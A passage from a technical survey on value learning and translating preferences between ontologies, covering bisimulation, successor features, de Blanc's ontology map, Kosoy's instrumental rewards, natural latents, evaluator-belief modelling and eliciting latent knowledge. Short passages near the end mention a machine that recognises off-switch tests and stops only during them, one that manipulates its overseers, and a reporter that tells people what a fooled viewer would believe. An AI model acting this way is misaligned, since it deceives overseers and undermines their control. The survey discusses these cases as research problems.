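| rewards, and the probability of moving to each group | how all the preferences below would change if the person became more or less patient |
| the value of each action under every policy | what a state is worth to someone who will go on to make mistakes |
| the value of each action, if the person acts optimally afterwards | how costly each possible mistake would be now |
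| the best action and its value | how much better one state is than another, for someone who acts optimally |
| the best action | what to do next |

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Each row's condition is weaker than the one above it, so it allows larger groups.

The shopper's preference for cocoa over nothing can be stated if the representation keeps the best action and its value, but the best action alone is not enough in general. Suppose the recipe needs cocoa and sugar, which are sold in different shops. The best action is to go shopping whether the shopper lacks one ingredient or both, so the two situations fall into the same group. The value is 0.81 when one ingredient is missing and 0.729 when both are, but the grouped model can't express a preference for already having the sugar. Walsh and colleagues add that planning with groups based only on the best action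 can produce the wrong policy, while the other four kinds are safe to plan with.

They illustrate the differences with a small grid world whose states record two coordinates, a colour and a counter. One action raises the counter for a fixed penalty. Another raises the colour, for a penalty that grows with the colour. An abstraction that preserves the optimal value of every action has to keep the coordinates and the colour. An abstraction that preserves only the best action and its value can drop the colour, which matters only to an agent that might raise it by mistake. An abstraction that preserves only the best action keeps a single coordinate, and planning with that abstraction fails.

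A value learner often needs to know about such mistakes. Once the shop delivers cakes, ordering one is a best action with or without cocoa in the cupboard, and it is worth 0.9 either way. An abstraction that keeps only the best action and its value can therefore merge *nothing* and *cocoa*. This loses no preference, because neither state is now preferred to the other. But suppose the learner sees the shopper start baking. Baking is worth 0.9 with cocoa, the same as ordering, but only 0.81 without it, because it wastes a step. The likelihood formula in the background section uses the value of every action, including the bad ones, so a learner that relies on it must keep the two states separate.

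People also make mistakes later on. If the shopper never bakes, cocoa is worth nothing to them. A learner doesn't know in advance which policy the person will follow, so to be sure of getting preferences like this right, it needs the value of each action under every policy.

*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a different test for language-model agents and measures how well a fixed agent performs when it sees only the compact state. This is a sensible test of whether the agent can do its job, but it doesn't test whether the compact state keeps the distinctions that matter to the user, who may care about things the agent doesn't need to know to succeed.

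### Bisimulation

The most demanding row of the table corresponds to an idea called *bisimulation*. A grouping is a bisimulation if, for any two states $s$ and $s'$ in the same group and any action $a$,

$$R(s,a) = R(s',a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{u \in C} T(s,a,u) = \sum_{u \in C} T(s',a,u) \ \text{ for every group } C.$$

In words, each action earns the same reward in both states and has the same probability of leading to each group. Putting every state in its own group always satisfies these conditions, so the useful bisimulation is the coarsest one, which has the largest groups. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) explains that bisimulation gets its name because two bisimilar processes can simulate each other, so an agent can do anything in one that it can do in the other.

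Dean and Givan's *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* gives an algorithm for finding the coarsest bisimulation. The algorithm starts from any grouping and splits groups until the transition condition holds. In the cocoa example, it can start with the grouping by reward, which puts *nothing* and *cocoa* together. Baking leads from *cocoa* to the cake group with probability 1 and from *nothing* with probability 0, so the algorithm separates them. Cocoa gets its own state because of what it leads to, even though nobody has given it a reward. The next section describes de Blanc's method for carrying a utility function from one ontology to another, which builds on an approximate version of bisimulation.

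Bisimulation often keeps more than a planner needs. It still separates *nothing* from *cocoa* after the cake deliveries begin, because baking works in one and not in the other. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) proves that bisimulation is stricter than the condition it proposes for near-optimal planning at several levels of detail. In realistic settings, exact bisimulation may also merge almost nothing. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that exact abstractions don't help where no two situations are exactly alike, so they study abstractions that merge nearly identical situations and prove limits on how much worse the resulting behaviour can be. However, these limits only concern lost reward, and a weak preference can vanish with little loss of reward. For example, the model may merge two shops even though a shopper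 slightly prefers the nearer one.

### New ends and longer errands

The coarsest bisimulation depends on the reward function, so it can merge states that a new end requires to be kept separate. Suppose the shopper can also use up the tin of cocoa to make a mug of hot chocolate. While only cake has a reward, a kitchen with a mug of hot chocolate and no cocoa is bisimilar to one with nothing in it. The coarsest bisimulation merges the two because both have a reward of 0 and the shopper has to buy more cocoa in either case. If the party is then cancelled and the shopper starts to want hot chocolate, the model has no separate state for the new reward. It may also have dropped the milk, which the drink needs but the cake may not.

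*Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) has a similar household example, in which a bisimulation records where the dishes are and how dirty they are but ignores the wallpaper. That works well unless somebody wants to redecorate, which requires information about the wallpaper.

Coarser abstractions are even more likely to fail when the reward changes. *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (2021) considers a grid of nine squares in which moving right is always the best action. An abstraction that keeps only the best action merges all nine squares into one group, while one that predicts future rewards needs three. When the reward changes, an agent can learn the new task with the three groups but not with the single one. Even an abstraction that predicts rewards may lack information that a later task requires. *Reward-Predictive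 Clustering* (2022) notes that the agent then has to go back to its original detailed observations and learn a new representation. A value learner can do this only if it has kept those observations.

Means can also disappear from a representation when a planner uses longer steps. Suppose an assistant's only available action is a complete errand, "go shopping, then bake". The errand produces a cake after two steps whether the assistant starts from *nothing* or from *cocoa*, although the trip to the shop is unnecessary if it already has cocoa. The two states are therefore bisimilar for this assistant, and its ontology no longer distinguishes having cocoa from having nothing.

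Huang, Freed and Choset (2026), in *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, study this effect in general. They define bisimulation over skills, courses of action that can last many steps. Two situations belong in the same group if they allow the same skills and each skill has, from both situations, the same expected reward and the same discounted probability of ending in each group. They prove that when an agent combines its skills into longer ones, any grouping that was valid for the short skills remains valid, and a coarser one may become possible.

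The researchers also trained models of a simulated four-legged robot that walks through a maze. With 20-step skills, the model's states carried only 56 bits of information, but the researchers could recover the robot's position from them very accurately ($R^2 = 0.98$, where 1 is perfect). With 5-step skills and a looser limit, the states carried 121 bits and gave the position less accurately ($R^2 = 0.90$). At equal numbers of bits, models with longer skills kept less information about the robot's joints. Joint angles are a means to getting somewhere, and a planner whose skills control the joints doesn't need to represent them. Leaving them out helps the planner, but for the same reason an assistant that planned household tasks in long errands could be unable to represent a user's wish to keep some cocoa in the cupboard.

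### One representation for many ends

One remedy is to require an abstraction that works for a range of ends. Huang and colleagues do this by hiding the goal from the part of their model that produces the abstract states. In theory, the best such model has a single abstraction that is a bisimulation for every goal in its training set.

*Successor features* achieve something similar by separating what a person wants from how the world works. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, begin by describing each situation with a list of numerical features and assuming that reward is a weighted sum of them. They attach features to transitions between states, but the derivation is the same for features of states, $R(s) = \phi(s) \cdot w$. The value of following a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is then

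$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \cdot w\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right] \cdot w = \psi^\pi(s) \cdot w.$$

The weights $w$ don't depend on what happens, so they can be moved outside the expectation. The remaining factor, $\psi^\pi(s)$, is the list of successor features. Each entry is the discounted total of one feature that the person can expect from $s$ onward. Successor features obey a Bellman equation in which the features take the place of rewards, so ordinary reinforcement learning methods can learn them.

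In the kitchen, let the first feature be 1 when there is a cake and the second be 1 when there is hot chocolate. Making hot chocolate takes one step from *cocoa* and, like making the cake, ends the episode.

| Policy | $\psi(\text{nothing})$ | $\psi(\text{cocoa})$ |
|---|---|---|
| shop, then bake | (0.81, 0) | (0.9, 0) |
| shop, then make hot chocolate | (0, 0.81) | (0, 0.9) |

A shopper who wants only cake has weights (1, 0), and one who wants only hot chocolate has weights (0, 1). The assistant from the start of the background section couldn't distinguish these shoppers by their receipts. With the table, it can still work out that each shopper prefers cocoa to nothing by 0.09. Cancelling the party sets the first shopper's weight on cake to zero, so that shopper no longer prefers cocoa to nothing, while the second still does.

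The two factors also separate two reasons an instrumental preference might change: the person wants something different, which alters $w$, or the world works differently, as when the cake deliveries change, which alters $\psi$. Barreto and colleagues give the example of an animal that values food more when it is hungry and water more when it is thirsty. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) describes each weight as a kind of "preference" for its feature. In principle an agent needs to relearn only the factor that has changed, though Barreto and colleagues concentrate on cases where the dynamics stay fixed.

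*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) makes clear that successor features belong to a particular policy. An assistant that had stored only the baking policy would calculate that cocoa is worth $(0.9, 0) \cdot (0, 1) = 0$ to the shopper who wants hot chocolate. It therefore needs several policies, and Barreto and colleagues show how to combine them. In each state, the agent uses the new weights to value every action under every stored policy, then takes the action with the highest value. They prove that this does at least as well as the best stored policy. If the stored values may be wrong by up to $\epsilon$, the guarantee weakens by $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, it weakens by 0.2, more than twice the shopper's preference for cocoa over nothing.

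A value learner has to choose its features before it knows what people want, so the features are an ontology and have the same limits as any other. Barreto and colleagues remark that assuming reward is a weighted sum of features is not restrictive, because any reward function could itself be one of the features, but this helps only a designer who already knows the reward function.

### The other parts of the plan

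Even with the right features, a description of a means can leave out constraints on how it is pursued. In 2025, John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that instrumental goals come with implied constraints that terminal goals lack. They imagine someone who wants to bake a chocolate cake and cares about nothing else. This person doesn't mind if the oven melts after the cake is finished, but if it melts while they are out buying cocoa, the cocoa is useless. Buying cocoa as part of the plan therefore means buying it without ruining the oven, breaking the eggs or spilling the milk.

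In the kitchen model, having cocoa is worth 0.9 if the oven works, and 0 if the oven has melted and there is no other way to get a cake. A system that treated "get cocoa" as its whole task would give both states the same score. Its ontology might not even distinguish them, because the oven affects neither the reward for having cocoa nor the route to the shop. The coarsest bisimulation for the cocoa task merges kitchens with and without an oven, while the one for the cake task keeps them separate. An ontology for a subgoal therefore has to represent what the other subgoals depend on, which a designer can't work out from the subgoal alone.

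Wentworth and Lorell extend the argument to a restaurant chef whose only terminal goal is the restaurant's long-term success. When a customer orders a cake, baking it is a subgoal. The chef doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so should avoid wasting any ingredient or damaging any tool that a future dish might need. In terms of successor features, the chef is uncertain about the weights. Suppose the next customer is equally likely to order cake or hot chocolate, and values the dish they order at 1. A tin of cocoa already committed to a cake is worth 0.45 on average, because half the time nobody wants the cake, while a tin kept until the order arrives is worth 0.9.

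Other chefs are also at work, each on a different dish. After using some eggs, the chef should put the rest back where the others will look for them, or tell the others where the eggs are. The ontology now has to include what the other chefs know as well as where the eggs are.

Many dishes need clean plates, free counter space and money. A chef whose terminal goal is to bake one cake might grab all of these at the start, while a chef who bakes the cake for the restaurant's sake would leave them available to the other chefs and might clear a counter for them. Wentworth and Lorell hope that a few constraints like this, on how shared resources are used, recur across most goals in the wider world. An AI that respected them would then avoid obstructing people whatever its terminal goal, and might not need a terminal goal at all. They think such an AI would be corrigible and would make its activities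 easy for others to follow.

### Objections to the restaurant argument

Several commenters objected that the chefs cooperate because they share an end. One said instrumental goals have little to do with it, since any two agents who know they want the same thing will coordinate. They predicted that an AI with only the generally useful subgoals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and saw no reason it would respect anyone with different ends. A defender of the idea replied that the constraints would rule this out if it interfered with the subgoals of a wide variety of ends, and that any robots the AI built would be available for other plans.

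This reply depends on which ends count. Another commenter noted that a chef's constraints do little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches. A third recalled a camping trip where a friend played loud dance music in the woods at night. The friends thought it harmless because nobody else was near, but the commenter worried about the squirrels and pigeons. The disagreement seems to be about whose needs belong in the model, and the theory of instrumental goals doesn't settle that. Other commenters thought the argument would fail in war or law enforcement, where the goal is often to obstruct somebody else's plans.

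Useful plans can also sometimes interfere with other subgoals. A restaurant may have to close for renovation, which temporarily stops the chefs from cooking or earning money. A person who knows the ultimate goal can check whether the closure is worth it, but an AI without an ultimate goal has no way to do this. One commenter expected that rigid constraints would either fail in unusual cases or leave the AI almost unable to act, and preferred a system that asks its users when an action looks hard to reverse.

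Plans also may not divide neatly enough for any of this to work. One commenter repeatedly split their own goals into subgoals to see whether these were natural units that might appear in other plans. They were not, though the commenter later thought this was weak evidence. Another suggested that an AI should explicitly track the variables that determine which things affect which. Objects mostly influence what is near them, so a cook can fetch cocoa without thinking about the oven only while the equipment stays in place. Under this proposal, the ontology would record the equipment's positions and condition as things to preserve.

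Prices might make the task more manageable. One commenter imagined an AI that assigns internal prices to iron ore, robot-hours and everything else its plans use, and adjusts each decision to those prices. Under suitable assumptions, including that demand for a good doesn't depend on who else has it, prices can support an efficient allocation. Each part of the plan could then take account of the others through prices, without a detailed model of what they require. The AI would still need a variable for everything it priced, including side effects such as noise and pollution. The commenter who had predicted batteries and robots found this mostly convincing but doubted that an AI could price damage to its reputation, because people's responses to its actions are complex and chaotic.

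## Theorems on carrying preferences from one ontology to another

### De Blanc's ontology map

The ontology map that Taylor mentions comes from Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). The paper concerns a single agent whose programmers wrote a utility function over the states of its old ontology, $O_0$. The agent has since found that a new ontology, $O_1$, describes the world better.

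Both ontologies are finite models like the POMDPs in the background section, but without the reward. De Blanc writes the transition probabilities for each action $x$ as a matrix $T^x$ and the probabilities of the sensor readings as a matrix $A$, with one column for each current state. The agent has the same actions and sensors in both models.

As in Taylor's scheme, the map $\phi$ goes from the new ontology to the old one, and the translated utility function, $U \circ \phi$, is an average of $U$ over the old states. De Blanc wants $\phi$ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. The map should match states one to one when the models have the same structure, and nearly so when their structures are nearly the same.

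De Blanc turns these wishes into a number to minimise by borrowing the idea of bisimulation, that each model should be able to simulate the other. This takes a second map $\psi$, from old states to new ones. (De Blanc calls it $\phi^{-1}$, although it need not be a true inverse.) The two maps together should minimise

$$\sum_{x} D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_{x} D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi).$$

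(The printed formula has an extra factor in each of the two sensor terms, which the sizes of the matrices rule out. The terms above follow the paper's verbal description.)

$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence summed over the columns of the matrices. The divergence measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and is zero when the two match exactly. The first sum tests how well the agent can predict what action $x$ does in the new model by translating its state into the old model, predicting the result there, and translating the result back. The second term tests whether a new state and its translation produce similar sensor readings. The other two terms repeat these tests in the opposite direction.

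In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or between them. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple hill-climbing program ten times from random starting points. The best map sent the ends and the squares next to them to their old counterparts, and sent the new middle square to each of the two old middle squares with probability of about one half. The translated goal gives a utility of 1 to the right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

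The agent should carry over the reward for standing at the right end, not the value of being on the way there. Suppose it earns one point for every step it spends at the right end, with a discount factor of 0.9. From left to right, the four old squares have values of 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. If the agent translates these values with the map, it gets 8.1 and about 8.55 for the second and third squares of the new corridor, a difference of 0.45. If it instead translates the reward and plans again with five squares, it gets 7.29 and 8.1, a difference of 0.81. The translated values are wrong because they still depend on the length of the old corridor. A narrow value learner that had stored only a person's instrumental preferences would have only such values to translate.

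### When there is no good map

De Blanc doesn't discuss what the agent should do if even the best map is poor, as it can be for the person who lights incense for ghosts. Suppose this person's ontology has two states, happy ghosts with a utility of 1 and unhappy ghosts with a utility of 0. Lighting incense always leads to the first and not lighting it always leads to the second, but the two states look the same. The AI's ontology has only one state. The best map sends that state to each of the person's states with probability one half, which leaves a total divergence of 4 bits. The translated utility is 0.5 whatever anyone does, so the AI has no reason to prefer lighting incense to not lighting it.

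This might be a sensible answer, but the agent gets no warning if it isn't. The procedure returns the map with the lowest divergence it can find, and de Blanc names no level of divergence above which the agent should distrust the map or ask somebody. Demski's suggestion that an AI should fail gracefully when no good translation exists would need such a threshold.

A map can also have a divergence of zero and still be wrong. Suppose a coin lies under a cup that nobody can ever lift, and someone wants it to be heads. Heads and tails have the same transitions and sensor readings, and de Blanc deliberately ignores the names of states, so a map that swaps the two passes all of his tests. The translated utility function could then prefer tails.

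De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and intractable for large ontologies. Even in the corridor, the program found several local optima, so a single run could end with a worse map. The paper leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, or an agent whose sensors or motors are replaced. This last gap matters for value learning because a person and an AI rarely have the same sensors or available actions.

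### Rewards that nobody can learn

The coin under the cup would be a problem even for an agent that never changed its ontology. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy (2019) studies agents whose rewards depend on hidden states, and begins with a case in which learning is impossible.

The world has three states, $s_0$, $s_-$ and $s_+$, with rewards of 0.5, 0 and 1. The agent starts in $s_0$ and has two actions, $a_-$ and $a_+$. Under one hypothesis, $a_+$ always leads to $s_+$ and $a_-$ always leads to $s_-$. Under the other, the actions have the opposite effects. The agent knows the reward function, and every mistake is reversible. But the agent receives the same observation at every step, so it can never learn which hypothesis is true, and the best policy under one is the worst under the other.

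If the hypotheses are equally likely, the agent can expect 0.5 points per step whatever it does, for a total of 5 with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that knew the truth would earn 0.5 at the first step and 1 at every later step, for a total of 9.5. Learning theorists call this shortfall *regret*, and here it never shrinks. Replacing the hidden reward with the agent's current estimate would only hide the shortfall, because the estimate is always 0.5 and the agent would seem to lose nothing.

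The problem in the three-state world is that no experiment could tell $s_-$ from $s_+$, not just that the agent fails to see its reward. Someone in Dominica who donates to a malaria charity may never see the result either, but it is possible to check whether people are healthier. Kosoy compares a preference between $s_-$ and $s_+$ to valuing the condition of a Flying Spaghetti Monster when the world would look the same whatever its condition.

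### States defined by their observable consequences

Kosoy's remedy is to attach rewards to what she calls *instrumental states*, which are defined by their observable consequences. "Instrumental" here does not have the sense it has in "instrumental preference", where someone wants a thing as a means to something else.

Kosoy defines instrumental states one step at a time. A one-step instrumental state gives, for each action, the probability of each observation. A two-step state also specifies which one-step state follows each action and observation, and so on without end. A full instrumental state fixes the probabilities of everything the agent might observe under every possible way of acting. Two hidden states that give the same probabilities for all of this are the same instrumental state, so $s_-$ and $s_+$ become one state and can no longer have different rewards.

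An *instrumental reward function* $R$ assigns a number to each instrumental state and has to satisfy two conditions. It must be affine, meaning that for any two states $\mu$ and $\nu$ and any probability $p$,

$$R(p\mu + (1-p)\nu) = p\,R(\mu) + (1-p)\,R(\nu).$$

The agent can't distinguish the mixed state on the left from a lottery between $\mu$ and $\nu$, so the two must have the same value. $R$ must also be continuous, which roughly means that two states that differ only in very distant observations must have nearly the same reward.

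The main theorem connects these functions with experiments. An experiment is a way of acting that is certain to stop eventually, together with a bounded score $r(h)$ for each record $h$ of what the agent did and saw. Kosoy proves that the average score of any experiment is a continuous affine function of the state in which the experiment began. Conversely, for every continuous affine reward $R$ with values between 0 and 1, there is an experiment $\pi$ whose average score equals the reward:

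$$R(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mu\pi}\left[r(h)\right].$$

In the simple case of the vacuum cleaner, the operator counts the clean squares by pressing Left and reading the sensor, then pressing Right and reading it again, scoring one point for each clean reading. This works wherever the machine starts, because moving doesn't change the dirt.

The experiment measures the state that existed when it began, and it may destroy that state. Kosoy illustrates this with Clippy, an imaginary agent that wants paperclips. Clippy has a closed box containing scrap metal and several running mice, with levers on the outside that control mechanical arms for bending the metal. The sounds from the box give only hints about what the metal looks like. Clippy can open a shutter to look inside, but this makes the arms flail and ruin whatever they have made. So Clippy has to test its methods by looking occasionally,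 and keep the shutter closed most of the time if it wants any paperclips to exist.

Under further conditions, an agent can also learn to act well on such rewards. Kosoy's example is a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold, but has to weigh some to find out which metal is heavier. Kosoy proves that if the agent can see a finite set of states but doesn't know their meaning, its average regret goes to zero as it becomes more patient, roughly in proportion to the cube root of $1-\gamma$. The agent alternates between pursuing reward and running the experiment that estimates it. The proof assumes that experiments take a limited time on average and that no mistake is irreversible.

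### What the definition leaves out

Rewards of this kind don't require an ontology map. Any hidden state in any model implies probabilities for future observations, so it corresponds to an instrumental state, and the reward function applies to it automatically. The representation also preserves the means discussed in the previous section. For example, having cocoa and having nothing are different instrumental states, because baking produces a visible cake only when there is cocoa.

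Someone still has to write the reward function. People state their preferences in a particular ontology, and a reward defined on the states of that ontology leaves the reward undefined for most other instrumental states. Kosoy considers choosing the simplest extension, measured by the length of the computer program that specifies the experiment, but leaves the question for future research. She sees no reason to expect de Blanc's method to produce a function that meets the affine condition. Her definition also fixes the set of actions and observations in advance, so a reward defined by what a person could observe does not automatically apply to an AI with different sensors.

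Instrumental reward functions can't express some ordinary wishes either. Someone who writes a will wants the money to reach their grandchildren, but won't be alive to observe it. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of a bodyguard robot that can save a person only by blocking bullets with its own body. The obvious way to model the robot's destruction is to add a special observation that it receives forever afterwards, but this makes every future in which the robot is destroyed the same instrumental state, with the same reward whether or not the person survives.

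Kosoy discusses several solutions. The robot's model could treat the robot after death as a ghost that still observes the world but can no longer affect it, as one might imagine a camera's video continuing after the AI connected to it shuts down. She calls this a very fragile construct. Another solution allows different rewards for states after death that no experiment can distinguish. This handles the bodyguard case easily but gives up the guarantee that the agent can learn. She is more hopeful about an agent that defers to an outside adviser before doing anything irreversible. This agent would help if the adviser acted to switch it off, but she had not yet worked out the proofs.

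Kosoy shows that letting the reward depend on the agent's past observations, as well as on the present state, is risky for anyone trying to infer goals. Every behaviour is then optimal for some reward function, so finding a reward function that fits the agent's behaviour would no longer be evidence that the agent wants anything in particular.

### Natural latents

Kosoy avoids translation by removing latent variables from the definition of reward. The alternative is to keep them and ask which ones are sure to have a counterpart in another agent's model. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) answers this question for two agents who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may use different latent variables. For value learning, the agents can be a person and an AI.

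A latent variable $\Lambda$ satisfies *mediation* if it fully explains the connection between the two parts, so that they are independent once its value is known:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

The variable $\Lambda$ satisfies *redundancy* if either part alone determines it, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a good approximate example. Measuring any one region of the gas gives the temperature almost exactly, and once the temperature is known, the positions and speeds of molecules in one region give almost no information about those in a distant region.

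The translation theorem assumes that the person's latent variable and the AI's both satisfy mediation. Under this assumption, the person can be sure that their variable is a function of the AI's, whatever variable the AI uses, if and only if the person's variable is a natural latent.

In outline, the proof first supposes that the person's variable is natural. Then $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine it, so they share the information in it. The AI's variable accounts for everything they share, so it must contain that information too. In the other direction, the AI could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as its latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. The person's variable can be a function of each only if it is redundant.

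Coin flips illustrate the case where the conditions hold only approximately. Someone flips a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times and divides the flips into two halves of 1,000. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent once it is known. It satisfies redundancy only approximately, because the estimate from each half may be off by about three percentage points.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a cruder variable, whether the first half had more heads or more tails. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, seeing only the second half leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this majority. Most of that uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins, for which the two halves often disagree. The theorem implies that the bias determines the first half's majority to within about 0.12 bits. The same bound would hold for an AI that had no concept of bias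 and instead described the coin's shape and the thumb's motion, provided its description explained why the halves resemble each other.

The cruder variable isn't a natural latent, because it fails mediation. If we know only that a coin comes up mostly heads, it could do so 60 or 90 percent of the time, so the number of heads in one half of the flips still helps predict the number in the other half.

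Wentworth and Lorell had earlier worked with a looser version of redundancy, which requires only that each part add nothing about the latent variable once the other part is known. Triples of variables that meet this version are easier to find in data. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof that whenever an approximate latent variable of the looser kind exists, so does an approximate one of the stricter kind. One step of that proof was invalid, and Wentworth and Lorell published a new proof in August 2026.

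### Are inconvenience and control natural latents?

Wentworth and Lorell stress that natural latents don't always exist, and their examples come from physics and statistics. Christiano's examples of narrow goals are harder to fit into this framework. One is getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anybody. Suppose a colleague cancels a dentist visit to make room for the appointment. Let $X_1$ be her reply and $X_2$ her calendar. If she politely writes "no problem", her reply doesn't reveal the inconvenience, so redundancy fails. Mediation probably fails too, since being busy that week would affect both her calendar and the tone of her reply.

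For control over a machine, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the machine's activity logs for Monday and Tuesday, two days on which nobody objected to anything. The logs could be the same whether or not the person was able to stop the machine, so neither determines whether they had control. Now let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the results of two surprise tests of the off switch. Each result shows whether the machine stops on command, and if this is a stable fact about the machine, then given that fact, neither result provides further information about the other. So "stops when told" could be a natural latent in the same way as a coin's bias. But a machine that recognised the tests might stop only during them, and the tests would then have identified a different variable. It is also hard to think of two tests that would each reveal whether a person's control was meaningful, in the sense that the machine had not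 manipulated them into wanting what it was going to do anyway.

Kosoy's framework handles the off switch better. A reward function can depend on whether pressing the switch would stop the machine, even if nobody ever presses it, because that is a fact about what someone would observe after an action. Neither approach could handle manipulation that no experiment could reveal.

A concept that fails Wentworth and Lorell's conditions may still have a counterpart in a particular AI. The theorem shows only that nobody can guarantee this in advance for every AI that makes the same predictions. It also doesn't give a method for finding the counterpart if one exists, so the two agents would still have to work out which of their words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world.

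### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, ask when a system can recover what a person wants from feedback if the person may misunderstand what they are judging. They do not require a guarantee that covers every AI. In an early experiment at OpenAI, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators approved because it looked like a grasp. If the system had known that the evaluators believed they were seeing a grasp, it could have attributed their approval to grasping.

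Lang and Forré describe a person's ontology as a list of features, such as "the ball was grasped". The function $\lambda(\xi)$ gives the true strength of each feature in a course of events $\xi$, and $\epsilon(o)$ gives the strength the person believes it has after seeing an observation $o$. Each feature $\omega$ has a fixed reward $R(\omega)$. The true worth of the events and the person's feedback are then

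$$G(\xi) = \sum_{\omega} \lambda(\xi)_\omega R(\omega), \qquad G_O(o) = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon(o)_\omega R(\omega).$$

The learner sees the feedback $G_O$ and wants to find $G$. A version of the cocoa example shows how knowing a viewer's beliefs can help the learner tell a means from an end. The viewer watches a clip of a shopper carrying cocoa home and scores it 0.9. They believe that the clip shows cocoa with strength 1 and, because they expect baking to follow, cake with strength 0.9. The score fits a reward of 0.9 for cocoa and 0 for cake, but also a reward of 0 for cocoa and 1 for cake. A second clip shows the same purchase and a broken oven. The viewer now expects no cake and scores the clip 0, so the reward must be 0 for cocoa and 1 for cake. A learner that assumed the viewer was judging only what was on the screen couldn't explain both scores.

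The learner can recover $G$ if its model of the person is *complete*. When any reward is possible, this means that the true feature strengths of every course of events must be a weighted sum of the feature strengths the person believes are present, given some set of observations. In practice, the person has to notice each relevant feature at least some of the time. Lang and Forré imagine an evaluator who judges code by four features, one of which is whether it has a security vulnerability. One sample has a vulnerability, but the evaluator misses it and so never believes that any sample has one. The feedback is then compatible with a reward function that favours vulnerabilities. Adding one sample whose vulnerability the evaluator notices solves the problem, even though they still miss the first one.

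This assumes that the learner knows the person's features and beliefs exactly, which is unrealistic. Lang and Forré relax the assumption by introducing *covering*. Model A covers model B if, for every reward function B allows, A allows one that gives the same worth to every course of events and the same feedback on every observation. They prove that if the learner's model is complete and covers the true model of the person, any reward function in the learner's model that fits the feedback gives the correct $G$.

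Covering doesn't require the learner to use the person's ontology. It is enough that a linear function $\Psi$ exists that translates the learner's features into the person's, both for what is true and for what the person believes:

$$\Psi(\hat\lambda(\xi)) = \lambda(\xi), \qquad \Psi(\hat\epsilon(o)) = \epsilon(o).$$

Nobody has to know what $\Psi$ is. But with a richer model, more reward functions may fit the same feedback, so completeness is harder to achieve.

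The main example has a two-by-two grid with a movable hand and a fixed button. The true reward is one point for each press while the hand is over the button. The evaluator looks at the grid from below, so they see left and right but not up and down, and they can tell when the hand makes a pressing motion. They don't care how the scene is oriented, so for them there are only three situations: the hand is over the button, next to it or diagonally opposite.

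The learner, by contrast, distinguishes all sixteen arrangements of hand and button. If it lets the reward for pressing take any value in each arrangement, the feedback leaves the reward ambiguous. For example, the learner could add a point for pressing in one arrangement with the hand next to the button, and subtract a point for pressing in the same arrangement turned upside down. The evaluator can't tell these two apart, so the extra rewards cancel out in their expectations and never affect the feedback. But if the learner assumes that rotating or reflecting the scene doesn't change the reward, it recovers the right reward, even though its ontology still makes distinctions that the evaluator's doesn't.

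This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to state a person's preferences in a machine's ontology, but it depends on knowing in advance which distinctions that person doesn't care about. It would give the wrong answer for someone who cared which way up the scene was.

To apply the theorem to real systems, Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representation of a very capable AI model as $\hat\lambda$, since researchers have found many human concepts represented linearly in such models. A second model, $\hat\epsilon$, would have to share the evaluator's blind spots. They suggest prompting the first model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. The learner would fit rewards to the feedback using $\hat\epsilon$ and then apply them to $\hat\lambda$. They call constructing $\hat\epsilon$ the most speculative part of the proposal. The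 theorems also require the translation to be exact, and Lang and Forré leave an approximate theory for later work.

### Translators learned from labelled examples

Paul Christiano and colleagues explained in 2021 why learning the translator directly may fail, and named the problem *eliciting latent knowledge*. In the direct approach, people label situations they understand, and an AI learns to map its internal state to those labels.

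"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the AI follows a given plan. A second part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train the reporter on cases where they can tell what happened.

At least two reporters fit these data perfectly. One translates what the predictor represents about the diamond, and the other works out what a person would believe after watching the video. They disagree only when people would be fooled, for instance if a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. More labels of the same kind can't tell the two reporters apart, because the people providing the labels would be fooled in those cases. In Lang and Forré's notation, the labels come from $\epsilon$,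 although the aim is to learn $\lambda$.

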